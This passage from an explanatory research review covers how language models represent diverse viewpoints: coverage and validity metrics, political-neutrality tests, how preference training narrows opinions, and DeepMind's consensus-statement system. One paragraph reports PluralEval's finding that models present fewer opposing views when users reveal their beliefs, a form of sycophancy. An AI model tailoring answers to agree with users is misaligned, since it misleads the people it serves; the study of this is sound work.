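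Poole-Dayan and colleagues also used the judge to score three models from later in 2025, for which they had no human ratings. Grok 4 got 0.35, GPT-5.1 got 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro got 0.19, the lowest score of all. An error as large as the judge's error for Claude (0.10) could reorder most of that list, so these scores are weak evidence about whether newer models cover more viewpoints.

### Coverage and political neutrality

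Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models whose replies covered more viewpoints tended to seem more politically slanted. They compared their coverage scores with slant ratings from *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025), which had people compare pairs of replies and judge their political slant. On the 15 questions that the studies share, the correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was r = −0.41. The model with the highest coverage, o4-mini, was the second most slanted in the other study.

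The paper's explanation is that a bland, centrist reply can seem neutral while representing hardly anyone, whereas a reply that spells out several positions gives readers more to object to. Another possibility is that the replies covered too few clusters for coverage to reflect balance. The political questions had 9.6 clusters on average, so a score of 0.36 means a reply covered three or four, and the formula allows these to all be on the same side. Openly favouring one side could therefore help a reply cover several clusters while also making it seem slanted.

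All of this is tentative because the correlation is based on seven models. If the two properties were unrelated, a sample that small would still produce a correlation of −0.41 or stronger about a third of the time. The comparison shows that a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, but it doesn't show that developers have to trade one for the other.

Companies that build chatbots mostly test for neutrality. OpenAI's test, described in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from different political positions and with varying emotional charge. A model grades the replies for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about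 30% less bias than their predecessors, and that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in real use showed signs of political bias. The second figure is a weak measure of bias in political conversations, because most ChatGPT conversations aren't about politics.

Anthropic published its own test in November 2025, in *Measuring political bias in Claude*. The test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair differ only in their political side, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it, and a grading model checks whether the two replies show the same depth, quality and willingness to help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the two sides evenly in 94% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%. On a separate measure of how often replies acknowledge opposing arguments, Sonnet 4.5 scored 28% and Opus 4.1 scored 46%.

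The gap between those figures shows how even-handedness differs from coverage. A model that writes a good one-sided essay for whichever side a user requests is even-handed, but each reader sees only one view. A model that declines every political question is also even-handed, which is why both companies also count refusals. Tests of even-handedness use a model to grade how replies treat opposing sides, usually two. OvertonBench checks for all the views its participants turn out to hold, and the people who hold each view rate the replies. The closest OpenAI's test comes to measuring coverage is checking whether a reply covers one side more than the other, but a reply could give two sides equal space and still omit a third.

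### Coverage needs validity

A model could raise its coverage by listing every position it can think of, which is why Wu and Bodhwani pair coverage with validity. With H for the views that people support and M for the views in the reply,

coverage = |H ∩ M| / |H| and validity = |H ∩ M| / |M|,

where the vertical bars stand for the number of views in a set and H ∩ M contains the views that are in both. A reply that lists the city's views A, B and C and seven others that nobody holds has a coverage of 1 but a validity of only 0.3. A reply that presents nothing except the most popular view has a validity of 1 and a coverage of 1/3. Researchers also have to remove duplicates first, or two paraphrases of one position would count as two views.

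OvertonBench measures how well a reply covers the views people hold, but not whether it also includes views that no one holds. A participant who finds their own opinion well represented has no reason to lower the rating because of these extra views.

DOCKETBench, a test based on public comments on proposed US regulations, shows how much the two measures can differ. Federal agencies must publish most proposed rules and consider the comments they receive. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments from 2016 to 2026. For the test, they selected 558 proposed rules on which people had made 43,371 distinct claims. They asked five models how each rule should change, split the replies into claims, and had another model judge whether each claim matched one that a person had made.

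GPT-5 made 38% of the human claims (coverage), but only 18% of its own claims matched a human one (validity). The researchers then had it write from the perspectives of seven kinds of commenter, such as an industry representative or a labour union, and pooled the results. Coverage rose to 60%, but validity rose only to 20%. According to the paper, most of the gain came from the number of claims, since models with these personas generally wrote three to six times as many. Looking only at coverage would therefore overstate how much the personas improved the model's representation of the public.

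Low validity in this test doesn't mean the models were wrong. Most of the unmatched claims were on a topic that people had raised but made a point that nobody had made, and some of those points may be good. Spangher and colleagues stress that they describe what commenters said and don't treat it as correct. New points could be useful when a model helps a citizen write a comment, but a model that tells an agency what the public thinks shouldn't add them.

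### Other sources of viewpoints

Spangher and colleagues also used DOCKETBench to check whether a model and a person took the same side when they made a point about the same thing, which coverage does not measure. Four of the five models agreed least with labour unions and most with government bodies or industry. The difference in agreement between the most and least favoured groups ranged from 7 percentage points for GPT-5 to 30 for GPT-4o mini. The models also tended to take moderate positions. GPT-5 mini opposed a proposal outright in 5% of its claims, compared with 30% of people's claims. In 18% of cases, models argued both sides of a point. Such a reply might satisfy people on both sides in OvertonBench, but in this comparison it counts as agreement on one side and disagreement on the other.

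Online discussions are an easier source of viewpoints than panels of paid participants. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) introduces PluralEval, a test built from comments in about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal conflicts. It splits the comments into single claims, groups the claims into distinct opinions, and uses a model to check which of these opinions the tested models express. The main finding is that models cover fewer opposing opinions when users reveal their own beliefs, even though these are the users who most need to see the other side. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to go along with the user. OvertonBench would miss it because its questions don't indicate what the user thinks.

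The public peer reviews of PluralEval raise some doubts about the measurement. In reply to one reviewer, Mundada and colleagues reported that their automated judge agreed with human raters on 80% of 100 test pairs. In most of its errors, the judge accepted an opinion that was on the same topic but subtly different, which inflates coverage. The researchers argue that this applies to all models, so comparisons between them remain valid, though a lenient judge could still favour models that write vaguely. Another reviewer objected that PluralEval counts the opinions covered by several replies together, while a user normally sees one reply. Ten replies that each argue for a different opinion would get the same score as ten replies that each present all ten opinions. Reddit's users are also disproportionately male, and the researchers agreed to describe their results as specific to the platform.

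Measured coverage can be much higher when replies are pooled. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares sets of book reviews by people and by models. When Gemini 2.5 wrote as different personas, its reviews together touched on 98% of the topics in the human reviews. That is much higher than any result from OvertonBench, but the test is also much easier, because a topic counts as covered if just one review in the set mentions it.

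Even people may be unable to get a perfect score, and the coverage framework in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, August 2026) takes this into account. It represents each text as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. Coverage is the share of human texts that have at least one model text within a set distance. The counterpart to validity is the share of model texts that lie close to at least one human text. The researchers then calculate both figures for a second group of human texts, equal in number to the model's, to show what a good score would be.

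They tested five small open models on creative tasks, such as thinking of uses for everyday objects and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. The second human group covered 89% of the first, while the models covered 35% to 47%, depending on the task. However, 94% to 98% of the models' texts were close to a human one, slightly more than for people (90% to 93%). The models wrote plausible texts from the middle of the human range and missed the unusual ones. A higher temperature increased coverage but made the models' texts less likely to be close to a human one. On the object task, raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 increased coverage from 21% to 50% and reduced the share of close texts from 97% to 92%.

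None of these tasks is about political or moral opinion, and the method measures how varied a set of texts is rather than what one reply contains. But Yang and colleagues' human comparison is worth copying, because nobody knows what a careful human writer would score on OvertonBench, which makes it hard to say how bad 0.39 is.

All these tests require a person or model to judge whether two statements express the same view, and models are unreliable at this. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a test built from debates on Reddit and the argument-mapping site Kialo, found that even leading models overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints in a text. An automated evaluation that made this error would count one view as two, which can change a score even when people's opinions stay the same, as in the car-free streets example. The error also matters for training, since developers can now use coverage as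 a training target, as in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*.

### Which views belong in an answer?

A high score is only desirable if the views on the list belong in the answer. Suppose some residents oppose car-free streets because they believe ambulances couldn't enter, although the city's plan exempts ambulances. One reply reports their view as they would put it: "Opponents point out that ambulances would be shut out." Another says that some residents worry about emergency access, and adds that the plan lets ambulances through. The second reply is better, but the residents may well rate it lower because it contradicts them. Checking validity doesn't solve the problem either, since people do hold the view. A reply that spreads a false claim can therefore get full marks under both formulas.

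OvertonBench reduces this problem by avoiding questions that depend on factual recall, but it can't eliminate it, because people's views on climate policy or tariffs depend partly on what they think the facts are. Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer doesn't resolve it either, because a popular error fails the first condition (suggestive evidence) but meets the second (wide agreement).

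Leaving out any view that rests on an error, the simplest solution, would mean that the residents who are worried about ambulances never learn about the exemption, and that a council member who asks why people oppose the plan gets an incomplete answer. The model would also have to identify which claims are errors, and models tend to treat open disputes as settled. *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* tested four models on 1,139 claims from Wikidata, an open database, for which the right answer depends on whose authority one recognises. None reliably acknowledged the dispute, and letting them reason before answering hurt more than it helped.

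It seems more sensible to apply the two conditions to different parts of a view. Whether ambulances can enter a street is a matter of evidence, and a reply should get it right even if many people believe otherwise. How to weigh emergency access against cleaner air is a value judgement, so the number of people who hold a view is a reason to include it.

It can't be the only reason, though. A minimum support of 5% would remove the one-person clusters from OvertonBench, but it would also exclude disabled drivers if they were 3% of residents, even though they may have the most at stake. Weighted coverage has the same drawback, since a reply that ignores these drivers loses only 0.03. A city that wants answers to include their view has to add it to the list deliberately, because neither their numbers nor the clustering algorithm guarantees that it will be there.

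## Why does training narrow the range of opinions, and can it be widened?

Preference training can turn a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in a model's answers, because it pushes the model towards whichever answer scores highest. This explains only part of the narrowing, some of which appears before any preference training. Some of the variety may also have moved inside the answers, so that one long reply now contains views that used to appear in separate replies.

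### How 60% becomes 98%

As explained earlier, if 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the reward model scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This follows from the Bradley-Terry formula, which sets the probability that a rater prefers A at σ(r(A) − r(B)). Developers then train the main model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ stands for the original model's probabilities, π for the trained model's, and KL is the same divergence as in the Jensen-Shannon distance. The penalty weight β sets the price of moving away from the original model. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* starts from the same objective. The exact solution is

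π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. It is the same for both answers, so it drops out of the odds:

π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

If the original model gave A and B equally often, the odds of A over B after training are 1.5^(1/β), where β is the penalty weight. With a weight of 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the model gives A 60% of the time, as often as raters prefer it. With a weight of 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives A 98% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other majorities.

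| Raters who prefer A | Model gives A, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | over 99.9% |

From an even start, then, the penalty weight does to the raters' split what temperature does to a model's probabilities.

The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the gap exactly, that training finds the best possible solution, and that the original model gave A half the time. If the original model gave A only 20% of the time, setting β to 1 would raise that to 27%, not 60%, so a β of 1 doesn't generally match the raters. Developers use various values of β and often rescale the rewards, so the 98% figure illustrates the mechanism and isn't an estimate for any particular chatbot.

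Better training wouldn't help, because the objective itself favors the lopsided result. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, cites a more general result by GX-Chen and colleagues that, under common settings, this kind of training aims at a distribution with a single peak.

### What pooled ratings hide

Different patterns of choices can produce the same reward gap of 0.41. Every rater may find the answers nearly equal and pick A 60% of the time, or 60% of raters may always pick A and 40% always pick B because they disagree about cars. The Bradley-Terry formula gives each text one score for all raters, so it treats both cases as noise around a shared preference.

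*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for whatever affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is. It proves that standard preference learning on pooled data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

The Borda winner is not always the majority's favourite. Suppose 55% of residents rank broad expansion of the car-free streets first, expansion with exemptions second and no change last, while the other 45% rank exemptions first, no change second and broad expansion last. Broad expansion wins 55% of its comparisons with each alternative. Exemptions win only 45% against broad expansion but 100% against no change, an average of 72.5%. The reward model therefore scores exemptions highest, and with a small penalty weight the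 main model will recommend them almost every time, although most residents prefer broad expansion. This may be a sensible compromise, but nobody chose the voting rule that produced it, and the model's answers don't show that residents disagreed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each text instead of a single score. A wide distribution indicates that people disagree about the text. The developer still has to decide what the main model should do with that information.

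Some evidence suggests that existing reward models handle disagreement badly. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies and 25 choices for each of 500 pairs of replies. The scores of six leading reward models correlated less well with the average human rating when raters disagreed, and also when the replies were of similar quality. The second result is weaker than it looks because replies with nearly equal average ratings leave little to predict, so the correlation would drop even for a good reward model.

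### How similar models' answers are

In the better-known part of their study, Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and sampled 50 replies to each from every model. They converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compared the embeddings using cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

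A single model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Replies from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two versions of Qwen, a Chinese model family, wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues call this similarity an artificial hivemind. Consulting several chatbots may therefore add less variety than one would think.

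Researchers disagree about how much less varied the replies are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that a similarity score of 0.8 seems high only when compared with the score for replies to unrelated requests, about 0.11. Two replies to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that replies with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So some convergence remains, but it is smaller than the raw figures suggest.

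The critics also found similar replies in their own sample of 15 models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In that sample, 80.5% of the metaphors about time mentioned a river, and the average similarity within a model was 0.805, so the similarity persists in newer models. It may not be a problem, since people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Without human answers to the same request, nobody can tell whether the models' replies are less varied than people's.

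Two other studies from 2026 include human answers. One of them, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, found an average similarity of 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people to the same prompts. The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, because one person can't answer the same question afresh many times. The models' answers were more alike than the people's, though the study had only about three human answers per prompt.

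Parikh measured how concentrated models' answers are without using embeddings. He gave 105 models, some as recent as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, one-word requests such as "Name a tree" and counted identical answers. The models named oak 95% of the time when asked for a tree, and chose "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked to pick a word. Their answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories for which he had human data.

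Word frequency alone does not explain this. Parikh calculates that if models chose among the same answers in proportion to their frequency in ordinary text, the top answer would have an average share of 12%, but its actual share was 63%. Newer models are not reliably more varied. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen releases became more conformist, while the fifth generation of Claude became less so.

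Trees and metaphors are very different topics from abortion or immigration, and there is little evidence about current models' opinions. Tom's Guide's *12 AI models were asked what they really think about humans* describes an informal experiment that ModelCompare published in October 2026. In 29 of 35 answers, the models' most controversial opinion about people was that people care more about belonging to a group than about the truth. The prompt was deliberately provocative and the researchers sorted the answers by hand, so this is little more than an anecdote. The surveys in which models put nearly all their probability on one option are better evidence about opinions, but those models are older.

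### Narrowing before preference training

If reward gaps were the whole cause, answers should become similar when preference training begins. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this using Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests and two model families, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, whose developers publish the versions from each stage of post-training. After the first stage, in which the model only imitates examples of good responses, the average similarity was already above 0.7 for most requests. Preference training and a further round of reinforcement learning raised it only modestly. Replies with different ideas also score about 0.7, so that level is weak evidence that the answers had already converged, but the small increase after the first stage suggests that reward gaps are not the whole cause.

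Fortier and colleagues then tried to control what a model converges on. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors on other topics, enough to teach it the format "X is a Y". The model tended towards particular comparisons for time, nostalgia, doubt and language, although none of them was in the training examples. Adding one example of the model's usual comparison for a topic raised that comparison's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When they instead added one example of an implausible comparison ("Time is a sandwich"), the model still compared time to a river. It adopted the implausible comparison only after training on five to seven copies of the example.

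These results suggest that post-training brings out and strengthens preferences that the model acquired in pre-training. Parikh's results with a one-word test also point to post-training. In three model families with published training stages, imitation of examples moved answers the most towards those that most models give. But Parikh also cites a study by Liu that traces the loss of variety within a model to preference training, and Schaeffer and colleagues cite one by Kirk and colleagues (2024), in which RLHF reduced diversity compared with imitation alone. The studies use different tasks and measures, and both imitation and preference training may well contribute.

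The formula for the odds allows for this, because it multiplies the reward's effect by the original odds. If imitation training leaves A at 80%, a 60–40 split among raters raises it to 86% even with a penalty weight of 1. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe a further link in *Verbalized Sampling*, arguing that raters tend to prefer text that sounds familiar. They model this preference as a bonus of α × log π₀(y|x) in the reward, so the solution contains π₀ raised to the power 1 + α/β. With α and β both at 0.1, the original probabilities are squared, and an answer that began at 60% ends at 69% even if the raters are evenly split on its content.

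### Does the variety move inside the answer?

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) interpret this narrowing more favourably. They accept that post-trained models give more similar answers, but argue that each answer covers more views. Asked five times whether the city should expand its car-free streets, a base model might say yes three times and no twice, while a post-trained model might give the case for both sides every time. Comparing whole answers would show less variety, even though every user now sees both sides.

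They tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, with 434 yes-or-no questions on controversial topics and 50 open questions from online forums. For each question, they took five replies from the base model and five from the chat version. On the controversial questions, the average overlap in vocabulary between a model's replies was 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat version. The chat version's replies were also about eleven times as long. GPT-4 sorted the replies by their stance. Most of the base model's replies answered yes or no, while the chat version consistently presented both sides in most of its replies.

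Lake and colleagues checked whether the chat version had lost anything useful by looking for content that appeared only in the base model's replies to the open questions. They found some, but GPT-4 rated most of the replies containing it as unhelpful. They conclude that post-training filters and combines what the base model would say. In a second experiment, they gave the base model sample answers and a short summary of the content they wanted. Its replies were almost as similar to the chat version's as the chat version's were to one another. This fits Fortier and colleagues' finding that the behaviour is latent in the base model.

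The test can easily miss minority views. A view that appears in 5% of the base model's replies will appear in a set of five replies only 23% of the time, and the temperature of 0.5 that Lake and colleagues used makes rare views even rarer. "Both sides" also covers only two sides, even when an issue has more. Lake and colleagues warn that the study doesn't cover perspectives that the base model lacks, and that models larger than 7B may behave differently.

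Later work supports half of the argument. In the metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 2025 and 2026 models, variety also moved from separate answers into single ones. Of 750 replies, 132 offered a menu of several metaphors, and most of the rarer metaphors appeared only in these. The researchers express variety as an effective number, the number of equally common metaphors that would be as varied as the actual mix. It was 6.2 for all replies but 1.9 for those that committed to one metaphor. However, the menus came mainly from five of the 15 models, so the pattern isn't general. Because one-word tests like Parikh's leave no room for a menu, they measure only the variety between answers.

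The other half of the claim, that little of value is lost, looks doubtful for opinions. On OvertonBench, models' written answers covered well under half of the viewpoints that participants held. This shows that presenting both sides falls far short of presenting the full range of opinions, but it doesn't refute Lake and colleagues, because nobody tested the base models on the same questions.

### Widening the range with prompts

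The easiest remedy is to reword the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, such as telling the model that it is a poet who avoids clichés or asking it to avoid what most models would write. All five increased the spread of the embeddings. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies that a model could sort by idea. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of replies that the model couldn't sort roughly doubled. So the wording became more varied, but the ideas may have become only slightly more varied. The study didn't test the quality of the replies.

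In Verbalized Sampling, the user asks the model for several answers, say five, with a probability for each, and then draws one according to those probabilities. Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that this makes creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request does. The method is meant to achieve distributional pluralism, needs no training and works on models that reveal no token probabilities. However, every answer requires a longer output, and the stated probabilities are only the model's guess. That guess may still be the best the model can give. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Meister and colleagues, in which models were generally more accurate when they reported a population's opinion distribution directly than when they reproduced it through repeated answers.

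Another option is to combine several models, but their similarity limits how much this helps. When Yang and colleagues pooled the output of their five small models on creative tasks, each additional model covered fewer new human responses. Although the full pool was larger than a single human sample, it still covered less.

### Widening the range with training

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to make the models in a team differ from one another. It connects a general model to several smaller ones, each trained on texts from a particular community. For Overton pluralism, the general model merges the smaller models' comments into one reply. For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best fits the requested perspective, and for distributional pluralism, it combines the models' answer probabilities. Developers can add a community without retraining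 everything else, but running several models for every question makes answers slower and more expensive.

Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues released in 2025, addresses an earlier step, the choice of answers that raters compare. If both answers say much the same thing, raters with opposite values can't express their disagreement, and no reward model can learn it. The researchers therefore generated sets of deliberately different answers and collected almost 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries. They report that comparisons between such answers make it much easier to learn the preferences of different groups. This mainly serves steerable pluralism. The method requires human labour, and the data alone don't widen the range of opinions, because a developer who pools all the comparisons into one reward model still aggregates them by Borda count.

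*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2025) changes the training target instead. The researchers assembled more than 90 tasks with many valid answers, including surveys and records of individual preferences, and trained models to match the distribution of answers to each task. On tasks they had not seen, the trained models often matched distributions and adapted to examples in the prompt better than both the base models and their usual post-trained versions. The method therefore helps with distributional and steerable pluralism, but it requires another round of training and data that record how answers vary. It does little for a user who wants to see every side in one reply.

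*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* is aimed at that user. Its reward has two main parts: the share of reference views that a reply covers, and the share of the reply's views that don't duplicate one another. Each view in the reply is matched with at most one reference view, so a vague sentence can't count as covering several. Coverage is weighted five times as heavily as uniqueness. Without the uniqueness part, the model padded its replies to match more reference views, and they kept getting longer. When both parts had equal weight, the coverage score on questions with five reference views fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

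The table shows some of the results. The first score is an automated test's average estimate of the probability, in percent, that a reply expresses a given reference view. The second is coverage on an adapted version of OvertonBench that uses Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of human raters.

| System | Reference views expressed | Adapted OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary request | 21.0 | not reported |
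| Qwen3-8B, asked for several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B after the new training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism, rebuilt with newer models | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The gain on the first test is large, but that test resembles the training data. A language model wrote the reference views for both the test and the training data, and people only reviewed them, so the score is a poor measure of whether replies include views that this model missed. The reward also doesn't depend on validity, so adding distinct views that nobody holds doesn't lower a reply's reward.

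The trained model's lead over GPT-5.4 disappears on the adapted OvertonBench, whose questions come from a different source. GPT-5.4 had no special training and was only told to give several perspectives, so anyone with access to a stronger model can get about the same coverage by asking for it. The new training is still useful for a small model that has to give several perspectives unprompted, and it keeps replies shorter than prompting does.

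## How is a model trained to write a statement that a divided group will endorse?

An ordinary reward model gives each text one score, regardless of the reader. Writing for a divided group requires a separate score for each member, because the same sentence may persuade one member and put off another. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system, built at DeepMind. One language model writes candidate statements, a second predicts how much each person would agree with each candidate, and a formula combines the predictions to choose a statement. People preferred the chosen statements to those of simpler systems, but most of the divided groups still did not agree unanimously.

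### From written opinions to one statement

The researchers needed many questions on which people disagree. According to Bakker's 2023 talk of the same title, they expanded 150 questions to about 3,500 using Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They filtered these down to 2,922, such as "Should we ban single-use plastics?" They set aside 302 of these, on separate topics, for testing.

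Participants in the UK worked in groups of four or five. Each group discussed four questions, communicating only through the model. Each member wrote a short opinion, and Chinchilla turned the group's opinions into candidate statements. The members then rated each statement on a seven-point scale for quality and for how much they agreed with it.

The two ratings can diverge. A shopkeeper who wants to keep the city's streets open to cars might give a clear statement in favour of car-free streets a 6 for quality and a 2 for agreement. Bakker and colleagues used the quality ratings to improve the writing. They took the statements that people had rated highly and fine-tuned Chinchilla on them, which means that they continued its training on this small set until it produced similar statements from a question and a group's opinions. (The main text gives the cut-off for high quality as 6, while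 an appendix gives 5 for the training data.)

The agreement ratings went into a reward model that takes the person's own opinion as part of its input. Suppose person i wrote opinion oᵢ on question x and agreed more with statement y than with statement y′. Training lowers the quantity

−log σ(r(x, oᵢ, y) − r(x, oᵢ, y′)),

which is the usual formula with oᵢ added. If the opinion is "Shops depend on passing cars", the model can learn to give a promise of delivery access a higher score than it would for a cyclist. The opinions thus supply some of the hidden context that pooled ratings lack.

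When a new group submits its opinions, the fine-tuned model writes 16 candidates. For a group of four, the reward model makes 64 predictions, one per person and candidate, and the formula combines each candidate's four predictions into a group score. The system returns the candidate with the highest score. Unlike RLHF, this selection step doesn't change the writing model, so the system can only find a good compromise if it is among the 16 candidates. If each candidate independently had a 5% chance of being acceptable to everyone, at least one of the 16 would be acceptable about 56% of the time.

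One example in the talk gives three opinions on lowering the speed limit on roads. One person thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some of the lower ones reduced and better enforced. Another wanted lower limits because fast driving causes pollution. The third was mostly happy with the existing limits. The model generated a statement that the limits were "currently appropriate" and that there should be stricter enforcement, particularly near schools, and more education about the effects of driving too fast, including pollution. The statement keeps the second person's concern about pollution but replaces their call for lower limits with a call for more education, which none of the three had proposed. The group might well endorse this statement, but it would be wrong as a summary of what they said.

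### From individual approval to a group score

The formula that combines the predictions is a social welfare function. Bakker and colleagues use a family of these functions from economics, with a parameter α that sets how strongly the group score penalises inequality. For n people with predicted approval u₁ to uₙ, the score is

W = ((u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α)).

At α = 0, W is the ordinary mean, the utilitarian rule. At α = 1, the exponent would require dividing by zero, so W is defined instead as the geometric mean (the nth root of the product). At α = 2, W is the harmonic mean, which is n divided by (1/u₁ + … + 1/uₙ). As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest approval in the group, so in the limit only the least satisfied person counts. Economists call this the Rawlsian rule, after the philosopher John Rawls.

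Suppose the reward model predicts that four residents would rate one statement about car-free streets 6, 6, 6 and 2, and another 5, 5, 4 and 4.

| Rule | α | Ratings 6, 6, 6, 2 | Ratings 5, 5, 4, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | **5.00** | 4.50 |
| Geometric mean | 1 | **4.56** | 4.47 |
| Harmonic mean | 2 | 4.00 | **4.44** |
| Minimum | no limit | 2.00 | **4.00** |

The first statement has the higher mean and product (432 against 400), and the second has the higher harmonic mean and minimum. The choice switches at an α of about 1.2. On the seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral, the first statement has three clear supporters and one opponent, while the second has two mild supporters and two neutral people. A city council that needs to act might reasonably want the first, but four friends choosing a holiday together would probably be better off with the second.

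All these rules assume that a 6 from one person means the same as a 6 from another, but there is little reason to believe this when a reward model is trained on comparisons. Adding 3 points to every score the model predicts for the fourth resident would change neither the differences between that resident's scores nor the quantity that training lowers. The predictions for the two statements would then be 6, 6, 6, 5 and 5, 5, 4, 7. The first statement would still have the higher mean, by half a point, but it would now also have the higher harmonic mean and minimum, although nobody's preferences had changed. The rules meant to protect the least satisfied person are therefore the most sensitive to the overall level of each person's scores, which the comparisons don't determine.

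The formula also works only with positive numbers, but the reward scores in Bakker's talk run from −10 to 10. A developer therefore has to shift or rescale the scores first, and for rules such as the harmonic mean, the size of the shift can change which statement ranks highest.

Some of the same researchers have since moved away from this approach. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) call it a "questionable assumption" that the strength of one person's preference can be weighed directly against another's. They also warn that weighing preferences this way may favor people who exaggerate how much they like or dislike an option. Their later system, the Habermas Machine, combines predicted rankings instead of scores and revises its statement in response to the group's critiques.

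### How people rated the statements

People preferred the system's statements to those of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with only a prompt. An appendix to the 2022 paper reports win rates of 79.9% and 82.0% against two prompted versions, one of which was given a few examples of the task. The system also did significantly better than the fine-tuned model without the selection step, which is a much closer comparison.

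To find out which groups were initially divided, Bakker and colleagues turned each question into a blunt position, such as "We should raise taxes", and asked members whether they agreed. About half of the groups had at least one dissenter. In rounds that began divided, the full system's statement won unanimous support 40.8% of the time, compared with 31.9% for the fine-tuned model without selection, 31.6% for the prompted model with examples and 33.8% for the prompted model without examples.

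Fine-tuning on well-rated statements made no visible difference to unanimity, and the gain of about nine points came with the selection step. Tessler and colleagues report a similar result for the Habermas Machine, in which predicting each person's ranking and combining the rankings contributed most to endorsement. None of the four unanimity figures is for a prompted model with the same selection step, so they can't show whether the system needed the fine-tuning.

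A 2022 model given only a prompt also got unanimous support from about a third of the divided groups. Much of this support probably comes from replacing a blunt position with a qualified one. Someone who rejects "We should raise taxes" may accept that the rich could pay somewhat more if the government spends the money well, and may have thought so all along. Unanimous endorsement is therefore poor evidence that people's opinions moved closer together. In 59% of the divided rounds, at least one member did not endorse even the best system's statement.

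With prompting alone, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla clearly beat a 1.4-billion-parameter version, but the gap was small after fine-tuning and with selection. Bakker points out that the small model benefited from training data collected with the large one, so the result doesn't show that a developer could have started with the small model.

Chinchilla is now much less capable than the models people use, so we can't infer from its failures with a simple prompt how a current model would do. Tessler and colleagues say that one could build a system like theirs by prompting chatbots such as Gemini, ChatGPT or Claude, with some benefits and some drawbacks. The 2022 results are better evidence that it helps to predict each member's reaction than that it helps to fine-tune the model that writes the statements.

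People preferred the system's best statements to the best human opinions more than 65% of the time, but the comparison favoured the model because the participants had been trying to express their own views, and nobody had asked them to look for agreement. A resident might write, "Close the centre to cars now, because the air is making our children ill." Even if this were the best-argued opinion in the group, the people who want no change would still reject it. The model, by contrast, had everyone's opinions in its input and had learned from statements written to find agreement.

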